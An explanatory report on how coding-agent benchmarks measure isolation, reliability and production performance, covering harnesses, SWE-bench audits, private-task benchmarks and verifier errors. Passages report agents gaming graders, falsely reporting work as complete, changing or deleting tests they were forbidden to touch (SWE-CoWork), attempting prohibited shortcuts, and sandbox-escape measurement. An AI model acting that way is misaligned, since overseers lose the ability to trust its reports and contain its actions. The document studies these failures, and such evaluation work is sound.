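# Benchmarks of coding agents on production tasks: what isolation and reliability tests measure and what they miss

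## The parts of a coding-agent benchmark

A coding agent is a language model together with the software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. This software, called the harness, supplies the tools, prompts and permission rules. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex CLI from OpenAI are two well-known examples. Programmers now give coding agents whole tasks, often without watching each step, so besides the agent's skill, it matters whether it stays within the limits its user has set and whether it works dependably.

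Evaluators use benchmarks to study isolation and reliability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for deciding success, so that different agents face the same work. This report covers benchmarks that use production tasks, which are taken from, or closely modelled on, software that real users depend on.

### One run, from instruction to score

In an invented example, a user of an open-source Python library that prints invoices reports that totals are wrong in currencies without decimals, such as the yen. A maintainer fixes the bug and adds tests to catch it if it returns. Later, a benchmark builder restores the repository (the project's code and its history) to its state just before the fix and puts it in a container, a closed software environment with its own copy of everything the code needs. The builder gives the agent the user's complaint as its instruction and withholds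 the maintainer's tests.

An evaluator starts the container and launches the agent. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, perhaps a search for the word "decimal". The harness executes it in the container and returns the output, and the model chooses the next command. After thirty such turns, the agent has reproduced the wrong total, changed eleven lines in two files, rerun the tests it can see, and reported that the bug is fixed. A run is one such attempt by one agent at one task, from a fresh start. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a "trial" and distinguishes the transcript, the full record of the attempt, from the outcome, the state in which the agent leaves the environment. In this example, the transcript includes the agent's report that the bug is fixed, but the outcome includes the edited code, which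 may still total yen invoices incorrectly.

A verifier, which can be a set of tests, a written rubric or a person, decides whether the run succeeded. Here it consists of the tests the builder held back plus the older ones, 42 in all. Two of them check the yen totals, and these fail on the old code and pass on the maintainer's fix. The other 40 passed before the fix and should still pass, so they check that the agent broke nothing else. The run counts as a success only if all 42 pass, though tests can be faulty and reject good work.

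Builders usually keep a known correct answer as well. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists it as the fourth component of each of Terminal-Bench's 89 command-line tasks, after the instruction, the container and the tests. Builders can use it to check the benchmark itself before any agent runs. The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) recommends submitting the correct answer, which should score 100%, and then an empty answer, which should score 0%.

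The usual headline number is pass@1, the probability that a single run succeeds, averaged over tasks. With T tasks, n runs at each, and c_t successes at task t, the estimate is

pass@1 = (1/T) × Σ (c_t / n).

Suppose an agent attempts each of four tasks five times and succeeds 5, 4, 1 and 0 times. Its success rates are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which average to a pass@1 of 0.5. A second agent that always solves two of the tasks and never solves the other two also scores 0.5, but it is more predictable, so a programmer could more easily learn which tasks to give it. The two agents' scores differ on pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k runs succeed) when k is greater than 1.

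### Why the score belongs to model and harness together

The model in the example worked on files only through the commands it wrote. The harness controlled which tools the model had, how much output it received and when it had to stop. The score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, although leaderboards often list only the model's name.

The effect can be large. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the same set of tasks depending on the harness. Differences have shrunk since then without disappearing, as results from the evaluation company Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page show for 500 tasks:

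| Model | Harness | Solved | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |

For GPT-5.5, the first two rows differ by 31 tasks. Mini-SWE-agent is a deliberately bare harness whose only tool is the command line, but it scored higher than both laboratories' own products. It took about four times as long and cost two to three times as much, so some of its lead may come from working longer rather than from better design.

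Vals AI gives nearly every model the same bare harness, which makes models comparable but doesn't show how they perform in the products people use. Terminal-Bench instead reports each combination of model and agent tool separately. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes Terminal-Bench's results, lists only the best combination for each model, so readers may mistake that combination's score for a measure of the model alone. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also records that scores on that benchmark rose markedly in February 2026, when the group upgraded its harness, environments and token limits without changing the models.

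### Isolation

The container in the invented run was a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the files, network and programs an agent can reach. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) classifies these limits along three axes: tooling (what the agent may use or execute), host (whether the underlying machine is safe from the agent) and network (what the agent may contact). A sandbox can be strict on one axis and loose on another, so the yen agent might have a full command line but no internet access.

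Evaluators use the term "isolation test" for experiments that answer different questions. One is whether the sandbox contains the agent, which a security specialist can study without a language model. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, treats this as a systems-security question, distinct from whether a model's outputs are aligned.

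Whether an agent can escape a sandbox depends on the agent's skill as well as the sandbox's strength. AISI built SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, to measure this. The test container runs inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined.

Evaluators have to measure an agent's inclination to escape its sandbox by watching whether it tries to, unprompted, while doing other work. Skill is a poor guide to this inclination. In cybersecurity tests, AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted prohibited shortcuts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. An agent that has never tried to escape may still be able to, while repeated attempts may do no harm if the isolation is strong.

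Many unwelcome actions take place entirely inside the sandbox. If the yen agent had also deleted a configuration file that looked unused, it would have gone beyond the request without leaving its sandbox. An out-of-scope action is one that the agent was technically able to take but that the user's request did not authorise. A safe success is a run that completes the task and causes none of the harms the test checks for.

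"Isolation" also means keeping the benchmark's answers out of the agent's reach, so that the score is valid. This takes work for tasks from open-source projects, because the human fix is public. Epoch AI gives its containers no network access and removes all project history after the date of the original report. Leftovers from earlier runs can also raise scores, which is one reason Anthropic wants every run to start clean. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), call this kind of leak solution contamination, and distinguish it from grader gaming, where the agent exploits a gap in the scoring. In CAISI's logs for one popular coding benchmark, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded through contamination and at least 0.2% through gaming. Containers can't remove answers that the model saw during training.

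### Reliability

Reliability here means how consistent an agent's results are across repeated runs, changed conditions and long sequences, as distinct from its average success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to measure it. The Princeton team took its categories from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

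In its plainest sense, reliability means getting the same result on repeated runs. For a task with success rate p, the Princeton team scores consistency as (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always or never succeeds and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Of the two invented agents with a pass@1 of 0.5, the erratic one averages 0.68 and the other averages 1. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the consistency score means little without the success rate.

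How well an agent performs when conditions change is a separate property. Rabanser and colleagues reran tasks with reworded instructions, with renamed or reordered data fields, and with tool faults injected at a probability of 0.2, then divided the new success rate by the original one. Most models handled the faults and altered formats well. Rewording, which programmers do every day without noticing, produced much larger differences between models.

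The Princeton scheme doesn't cover dependability over long sequences of requests. The yen run ended with one patch, but a real user comes back with another request, and the agent then builds on its earlier work, so mistakes can compound. OpenHands' *AI Coding Benchmarks Explained*, a guide from a company that sells a coding agent, lists long work and recovery from failure among the things leaderboards rarely show.

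The last sense is detecting when the work has failed. The yen agent reported success, and if it was wrong, the user may find out from a customer. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their own confidence after each task, then measured the calibration and discrimination of those ratings. Calibration is whether work rated at 80% succeeds 80% of the time, and discrimination is whether successes receive higher ratings than failures. An agent with a pass@1 of 0.5 that rates every patch at 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which patches to inspect. In the Princeton results, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination improved on only one of the two benchmarks.

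Across 15 models released over 24 months, the team found large gains in success but only small gains in overall reliability. The tasks came from a general-assistant benchmark (165 tasks) and a customer-service one (26), each run with a single harness. Neither tested coding, so the finding is a reason to check whether coding agents show the same gap, but it doesn't establish that they do. The team also scored safety but left it out of the overall figure, arguing that an average hides rare but catastrophic errors.

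### SWE-bench, 2023 to 2026

The yen example follows the pattern that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set for the field. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had been merged, resolved a reported issue and changed the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks. The average codebase had 438,000 lines, and the average human fix touched 33 of them. The models of the day were given files selected by a text search and wrote a patch without running any code, so the first scores were not agent scores in the present sense. The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

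Some SWE-bench tasks were hard only because their instructions were vague or their tests unfair. In August 2024 OpenAI, working with the SWE-bench team, released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks screened for these flaws. A group of 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks, with three developers to a task, and 68.3% were removed. The 500 were chosen from the remainder. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, compared with 16% on the full set. Verified scores became the ones that laboratories quoted at product launches.

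On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons to distrust the benchmark. An audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Every leading model OpenAI examined could also reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks were broken.

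Scores on Verified kept climbing anyway. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on Vals AI's table, nine other models had scored 92% or above, and Vals AI had stopped running new models on the benchmark. Little room for improvement remained, since even the human fixes passed only 98.56% of the time when the Centre for Software Excellence submitted them ten times. The 97% is also odd given the audit. OpenAI had judged some 82 of the 500 tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass fairly, and a model that fails only 15 tasks must have passed at least 67 of those. Either the audit was too severe or models know the answers from training. OpenAI's evidence on memorised fixes supports the second explanation for at least some of those tasks.

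### Who runs the tests

Nearly every evaluator that isn't a laboratory calls itself independent, but the word can refer to who wrote the tasks, who ran the agent, who paid for the evaluation, or who gains from the result.

AI laboratories sell the models they test. OpenAI helped build SWE-bench Verified, reported its own scores on it, audited it and retired it. It was not an independent evaluator in the ordinary sense, although its audit counted its own GPT-5.2 among the contaminated models. Public institutes such as CAISI and AISI answer to governments and don't sell agents.

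University groups choose their own questions but may need help paying for the tests. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, thank OpenAI and Google, whose models they tested, for computing credits. The SWE-bench team, which began at Princeton and Chicago, marks the leaderboard entries that it ran or directly checked. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the software developer Willison (2026) welcomed a new round of the team's runs because the laboratories had not reported the figures themselves. These results are independent in the sense that someone other than the laboratories ran the agent.

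Companies that sell training data, including Snorkel and Mercor, also publish benchmarks, and they have a commercial reason to show where models still fall short. Their choice of verifier can change which model ranks first. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that on this Snorkel benchmark, Fable 5 scored 29.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 15.9% under a rule that counts design quality. Under the basic rule, GPT-5.5 led by 56.8% to 46.5%.

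After the laboratories, companies that sell tools have the most direct interest in benchmark results. OpenHands publishes an index of agent performance and ends its guide to benchmarks by inviting readers to run their evaluations on its product. Commercial evaluators can also have ties to the laboratories. In its guide, Anthropic thanks Vals AI and the Terminal-Bench team among the "customers and partners" it has learned from. This is not evidence that any score is biased, and Vals AI ranks Anthropic's own Claude Code below a bare harness running the same model.

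## Tasks taken from production work

The yen bug is easy to turn into a benchmark task because the complaint describes the fault, the fix changes two files, and everything the agent needs is in one public repository. SWE-bench Verified consists largely of tasks like this, and Epoch AI calls it a somewhat biased subset of real-world coding because its issues come with clear descriptions.

Work inside a company often involves private code, changes that can affect several services (programs that run separately and call each other), and rules that no outsider would guess. Requests may be only a sentence or two long and may leave out facts that colleagues know. Benchmark builders now put all of these features into tasks. The features make scores more relevant to daily work, but they also make a test harder to repeat and a failure harder to explain.

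### Which changes agents fail at

Benchmark tasks usually carry a label such as "bug fix" or "new feature", but tasks with the same label can demand very different work. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared 2,487 Python tasks from five public benchmarks by measuring the human solution to each. They used three measures:

- Spread is the share of the repository's directories that the solution reaches.
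- Novelty is the number of added lines divided by the number of added and deleted lines together. A fix that adds seven lines and deletes four scores 7/11, or 0.64.
- Centrality combines four properties of the code that the solution changes: how much of the project imports it, how much it imports, how often recent commits touched it, and how large and complex it is.

Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three measures, partly because their tasks are made differently. FeatureBench tasks require the agent to restore working code that was deleted from a project, so most solutions consist almost entirely of added lines. FeatBench uses only real changes that modify existing functions without adding or removing any. Both are labeled "feature" benchmarks, but a team that maintains an old product would probably learn more from FeatBench.

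Shayanfar and colleagues then ran three Claude models in Claude Code and three Qwen models in Qwen Code on every task, 14,922 runs in all. All six models failed more often when the solution touched more directories, and when the code was complex, had many dependencies or had changed often. Failures were also more common when the solution mixed additions with deletions, perhaps because adapting existing behaviour is harder than adding to it. The associations were modest, with Cramér's V between 0.14 and 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't establish causes, since the benchmarks differ in many ways at once and one of them, FEA-Bench, supplies 1,401 of the tasks.

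Scores have also fallen where builders deliberately made tasks larger. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, reference solutions change on average 89% more lines and 67% more files than in the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, while Gemini 4 Argon dropped from 47.5% to 26.3%. Cognition also tightened its grading, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to task size.

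### Brief instructions

Benchmarks also differ in how much they tell the agent. FEA-Bench supplies the names and expected inputs of the functions to write, but FeatBench doesn't. A score that depends on such hints is of little use to an engineer who normally gives the agent only a user's complaint.

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Specific Labs' Real-SWE, described below, measured how brief requests affect coding agents' performance. The researchers compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with an incidental detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark statements were that sparse. The researchers then had a language model rewrite 381 of the benchmark tasks to match the real requests,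 without changing the code or the correct solution.

All seven models tested did worse on the rewritten tasks, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and 6.4 on average. Their ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro moving from fourth to second. For bug fixes, a sentence about the desired behaviour raised the success rate by about 8 points, while steps to reproduce the fault and details of the user's computer made no measurable difference. For new features, explaining why the user wanted them raised it by up to 7 points. Whether the wording was casual or formal had little effect.

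A failure is harder to interpret when the request is short. If a user reports that a program crashes on empty input, one programmer might return an empty result and another might show an error message. Hidden tests written for the original, longer request may accept only one of these, so some of the 6.4 points may come from agents that made a different reasonable choice. Real users can also answer an agent's questions or correct its first attempt. Kim and colleagues kept only the opening request of each session, so their result may overstate how much short requests hurt agents in practice.

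*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) treats working out unstated requirements as part of the job. Its requests routinely omit the file to change, the exact interface and the unusual cases, so the agent has to recover them from the workspace. A plausible solution can still fail if it breaks what the builders intended. Specific Labs limits the unfairness with a rule that a task's instruction must state any behaviour its verifier requires, unless the agent has a reasonable way to discover it.

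### Company rules and connected services

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (September 2026) describes ten tasks from private codebases that the lab licensed from companies. One company runs an events app with more than 200,000 users, and another runs a finance platform that has processed over 100,000 bank statements. Depending on the task, the agent may also have access to databases, an imitation of Amazon's cloud services, a ticket tracker, Slack or email.

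Specific Labs tested eight pairs of model and harness. Most pairs used the model maker's own harness, because engineers in companies work that way. Each pair attempted each task eight times, for 640 runs. The resolution rate is pass@1, and the last column below shows the equivalent number of successful runs.

| Model | Harness | Resolution rate | Successes in 80 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 38.8% | 31 |
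| GPT-6 Astra | Codex CLI | 33.8% | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini CLI | 31.2% | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | Claude Code | 28.8% | 23 |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 23.8% | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Muse Code | 23.8% | 19 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 18.8% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 16.2% | 13 |

First and second place differ by four runs, and with only ten tasks, the ranking of agents with similar scores means little. The overall level of performance is more informative, as the best agent failed in three of every five runs on work that the companies' own engineers do.

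One task concerns a billing service that issues every invoice without tax. The instruction is about 170 words long, and the agent must first work out which tax treatment applies. Some businesses on the platform maintain their own tax rate, some want an outside provider, TaxJar, to calculate tax for the buyer's location, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers pay no tax in any of these cases.

Suppose a business that sets its own 8% tax rate sells something for $100. The invoice should show a rate of 8%, tax of $8 and a total of $108, but if the customer is exempt, the tax should be zero. An agent that checked for exemptions only when it called TaxJar would produce many correct invoices but overcharge this business's exempt customers.

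When TaxJar calculates the tax, the service must send it both addresses, the priced items and the product category. The service must use TaxJar's test or live system, depending on the business's account. If TaxJar rejects an address, the service must report the problem and still issue the invoice. Invoices between European parties must show both sides' VAT registrations. After the customer pays, the service files the sale with TaxJar under the invoice number, so the company's tax returns match its records.

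These steps take only ordinary programming skill. They are hard because the rules are specific to this company, the agent must find where the code stores each setting, and a mistake in one place may show up only later in another system. For example, an invoice can look correct even though the sale was not reported.

Production tasks take more work to run fairly. The benchmark's builder has to supply a working copy of every service and reset it to the same starting state before each run, and a faulty copy can make a correct solution fail. Developers also update agent harnesses often, so someone who repeats the test six months later with the same model may be using a different version of the harness.

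In July 2026, Gaba, Mathur and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* on a test that the data company Databricks had built from its own engineers' work. They chose recent pull requests that were written by people, had good tests and stayed within a few modules. They rewrote each description to state the goal without giving away the solution, and withheld the tests from the agents. They also rewrote by hand any test that would have rejected a valid alternative solution.

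Claude Opus 4.8 completed 87% of these tasks at $1.94 each, and Sonnet 5 completed 81% at $2.09 each. Opus 4.8 costs about 1.7 times as much per token (the unit of text providers charge for), but Sonnet 5 used 1.9 times as many tokens. GLM 5.2, an open model, cost $1.28 per task, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of Opus 4.8. Changing the harness more than doubled the cost in some cases but did not affect quality, whereas in Vals AI's results on SWE-bench Verified it changed scores as well.

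The best score at Databricks was more than twice the best score on Real-SWE, although Real-SWE included newer models. The most likely reason is the choice of tasks. Databricks kept self-contained changes and described them clearly, while Specific Labs wanted changes that cross several parts of a business. Shayanfar and colleagues also found that agents fail more often on widely spread changes. But the two tests also differ in code, graders and harnesses, and the Databricks article doesn't give the number of tasks behind its percentages.

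### Requirements held by colleagues

An agent on the invoice task can find what it needs in the request, the code or a connected service. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark from November in which the agent must get much of that information from other people. It has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories and 11 programming languages. Each places the agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, who have their own responsibilities and know only part of what matters. The agent has to find the right people, reconcile conflicting evidence and build what they need.

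KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), a German account of the study, reports that the agent starts with a handoff note of about 200 words, a project board, documents and old chats, and has eight hours. On average, six colleagues hold the important requirements. The reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, about ninety times the size of the average fix in the original SWE-bench.

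GPT-6 Astra passed 62.9% of the tests for new behaviour but completed only 8 of the 101 assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 63.8% and completed 7. None of the other nine models completed more than one. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, which is a strict rule for work of this size. If an assignment had ten requirements and an agent had an independent 63% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all ten only about 1% of the time.

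The researchers also gave two of the models the complete requirements at the start. Astra's share of passed tests rose to almost 79%, but it completed 8 assignments, the same number as before. In the ten-requirement example, a rise from 0.63 to 0.79 would lift the completion rate from 1% to 9%. Astra made no such gain, which suggests that most assignments contain at least one part that it fails to build even with the full specification.

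In recorded runs, Claude Opus 5.5 put 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. The researchers traced many of the failed tests to a particular requirement, and in 56% of these the agent knew the requirement but did not meet it. Of the requirements it reported as complete, 31% failed their tests. Agents also changed or deleted test code in 15 of 94 assignments that expressly forbade changes to existing tests.

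Simulated colleagues make this kind of test possible, but they can also distort the results. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays all of them, and KIberblick notes that the researchers didn't examine whether real colleagues would answer differently. If a simulated colleague withholds something it should have revealed, even a good agent may fail. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which changing only the simulator changed agents' scores.

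CoworkerBench, a set of simulated workplaces for everyday office tasks, tries to limit the variation between runs of the same task. It uses ordinary program code, rather than a language model, to control when a simulated colleague may act, and it discards any run in which a scripted event didn't happen as written. CoworkerBench reports finding no other benchmark, including SWE-CoWork, that checks every run this way. A language model still writes most of what the colleagues say, so two runs of the same task are never quite identical.

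### Private tasks and outside checks

The main argument for using private code is that a model can't have learned the solution from the internet. Leaked solutions were one of OpenAI's reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compared models' results on newly collected tasks and on Verified, and concluded that leaks might have inflated some models' scores.

It is harder to tell how much leaks affect a particular score. Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well on the private Databricks tasks as it did on the public SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's runs. A model can therefore score high without leaked solutions, though the Databricks tasks may have been easier.

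Private tasks can leak in other ways. Some of the first scores at Databricks looked too good, so Gaba and colleagues read the records of the runs. They found that agents could still reach the correct solution inside the test environment, and they blocked that access. Evaluators who test a commercial model must also send its maker the instruction and parts of the code, so the task's secrecy depends partly on how that company handles the data.

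When a benchmark's tasks are private, outsiders have to take its results on trust. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* raises this objection to benchmarks that vendors build from their customers' sessions, such as CursorBench, from the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Outsiders can't tell which tasks the vendor chose, whether the choice favours the vendor's own agent, or whether the mix resembles anyone else's work.

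Outsiders also can't check Real-SWE for faulty tasks. OpenAI could estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were faulty because it could inspect them. If Real-SWE had the same share, three of its ten tasks would be unreliable, and readers would have almost no way to know. Specific Labs chose the tasks, ran the agents and published the scores itself.

Some benchmarks publish part of their task set and hold back the rest. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* divides its 1,865 tasks into 731 public ones, 858 that it holds back and 276 from the private code of 18 startups. A model that does much better on the public tasks than on comparable hidden ones may have memorised some answers. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) contains 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for open-source projects, with a median request of 148 words and a median solution of 471 changed lines. The builders released 24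 of the tasks, with their graders and results. Readers can judge the quality of those 24 but have to assume that the other 76 are similar. The builders also selected tasks that were difficult for current models, so the leading score of 67.3% doesn't estimate how much ordinary work an agent can do.

Tencent's team publishes everything, including the tests and solutions, but it rewords each request so that a web search won't lead to the original discussion. It also plans to refresh the tasks over time. Of its 80 coding tasks, 46 have no public code. Models may have trained on the original code for the other 34, and future models may train on any of the published tasks. *SWE-rebench* avoids much of this by steadily adding new tasks, but scores from different months then come from different tasks and are harder to compare.

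Commercial interests are another reason for outside checks, because many of the companies that have suitable private code, or can pay for it, also sell related products. Turing's *SDLC Benchmark & RL* offers tasks from private enterprise code alongside environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Turing describes its benchmark as free of contamination, but customers have to trust the company to keep test and training tasks apart. Cognition argues that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved" and cites its experience with Devin, the agent it sells. CoworkerBench's corresponding author works at Mercor, which sells training data.

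Databricks has a commercial interest in the results. Gaba and colleagues conclude that only a mix of models gives the best quality for the money, and they recommend two Databricks products, one for switching between models and harnesses and one for routing requests to them. Databricks also offers Genie Code, an agent for data work that it says is more accurate and cheaper than general coding agents.

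The coding benchmark was still useful to the company, which decided based on its results to send more routine work to cheaper models. Any company with a store of reviewed changes and good tests could build something similar. Its engineers could inspect every task, and the results would show how well agents handle the company's own code.

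## How finished work is graded

A company that turns its own past code changes into benchmark tasks, as Databricks did, usually reuses the tests its engineers wrote for those changes. Because the engineers had one particular solution in mind, these tests sometimes misgrade solutions that take a different approach. Auditors have estimated how often this happens on two of the best-known coding benchmarks, and other evaluators have tried different ways of grading.

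### Rejecting correct work and accepting wrong work

Evaluators call it a false negative when a verifier rejects correct work. Suppose the maintainer who fixed the yen bug added a function called `round_total`, and one of the hidden tests calls it. An agent instead corrects the rounding inside an existing function. Every invoice now shows the right total, but the test fails because the project has no `round_total`.

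The opposite error, a false positive, happens when the tests check too little. The user complained about all currencies without decimals, but suppose the hidden tests use only yen invoices. An agent that adds a special rule for the yen passes all 42 tests, although invoices in Korean won are still wrong. Graders can't rely on the agent's own account to tell whether the work is correct, because agents sometimes report success on work that fails.

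### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro

The best score on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI, which had recommended the benchmark, then audited those tasks in two stages. An automatic filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

OpenAI reviewed the 286 tasks in two ways. In the first review, coding agents investigated each task inside its repository, where they could run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five experienced software engineers judged each task from its instructions, tests and human fix before they looked at any automatic analysis. The first review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the second found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates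 that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Some tests required details that the instructions never gave, like the name `round_total`. Some instructions left out a requirement that an agent couldn't reasonably guess, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These faults tend to produce false negatives. Tests that cover too little of the requested feature let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose insufficient coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The agents may have missed more of these cases because they looked closely at failed attempts, which don't include wrong solutions that passed.

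Both counts depend on the filter. OpenAI didn't give the other 445 tasks the deeper review, so its estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed. The engineers also saw only tasks the filter had flagged, and "not broken" was never their most common verdict on a task. Either the filter was very accurate or the engineers expected to find faults. Including some unflagged tasks would have helped to show which.

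A model can still pass a broken task. A model that scores 80.3% has passed about 587 of the 731 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agents judged broken in their review. An auditor has to check the solutions to learn how many runs were graded wrongly.

### Datacurve's audit and DeepSWE

In May 2026, the company Datacurve checked how accurately SWE-bench Pro's tests grade solutions, and published the results alongside its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, it drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for a total of 900 runs per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of the solutions the model judged correct and accepted 8.5% of those it judged wrong. For DeepSWE, the rates were 1.1% and 0.3%.

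The effect of such errors on a score is easy to work out. If an agent truly solves a share s of its runs, and the verifier rejects a share r of correct solutions and accepts a share a of wrong ones, then

measured score = s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a.

At Datacurve's error rates for SWE-bench Pro, an agent that solved 60% of its runs would score 49%, and one that solved everything would score 76%. But the best score OpenAI reports is 80.3%, so those rates can't hold for every model across the whole public set. Datacurve's 30 tasks may have been unrepresentative, or the judge may have marked some wrong patches as correct. Some models may also have been trained on the human fixes, which would help them pass even unfair tests.

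Datacurve had an interest in the result of the comparison, and its own judge decided what counted as correct. If that judge shares the assumptions of the people who wrote DeepSWE's verifiers, it will miss errors that follow from those assumptions, and DeepSWE's error rates will look too low. The criticism of SWE-bench Pro is better supported because OpenAI also found many faulty tasks in it, using a different method.

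DeepSWE's design addresses the `round_total` problem. Epoch AI describes 113 tasks across 91 active open-source repositories in five languages. The task writers created them from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix for a model to learn. They also wrote each verifier by hand to check what the program does, however the agent built it. One task asks for an extension to the ABS programming language that lets users take, say, every second item from a list. A verifier can run a short ABS program and compare its output with the right answer, without calling any function that the agent had to name.

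*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that solutions in DeepSWE need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.5 led with 70%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58%. The article also reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its indices. This approach requires human labour and may be less realistic, since nobody using these projects had asked for the changes.

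### Repairing Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows that careful review before release isn't enough to catch every faulty task. People and language models had reviewed its 89 command-line tasks, and testers had looked for ways to exploit them. Within months, there were more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to repair the benchmark and measure the effect of the repairs.

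Their method uses three language model agents to review a task. The first gathers the task's files, records of past runs and user complaints. The second assigns a fault category and proposes a repair. The third challenges that verdict and reruns the known correct answer to see whether it still passes. The benchmark's maintainers then decide what to change.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 revised 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks. In 16 of them, the tests didn't match the instructions. One task's tests, for example, required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instructions didn't mention. Twelve tasks had broken since release because something they relied on outside the benchmark, such as a software package or a website, had changed. Eight gave the agent, the reference answer or the tests too little time, memory or processing power. Some tasks had more than one fault.

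Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. These are the average pass rates for some of the repaired tasks:

| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| query-optimize | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| overfull-hbox | 53.3% | 36.7% |

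For the first five tasks, agents had often produced valid solutions that the old verifiers rejected. The last row shows a false positive. A fault in the environment had left the overfull-hbox verifier without a reference to compare against, so it gave credit for outputs that the repaired verifier rejects.

Pass rates rose on 17 of the 28 tasks, fell on 10 and stayed level on one. The changes raise the average score across all 89 tasks by about 4.2 points, of which 3.4 come from the first five tasks in the table. Fixing the verifiers for those five tasks could therefore have removed most of the error, but no one knew in advance which five they were.

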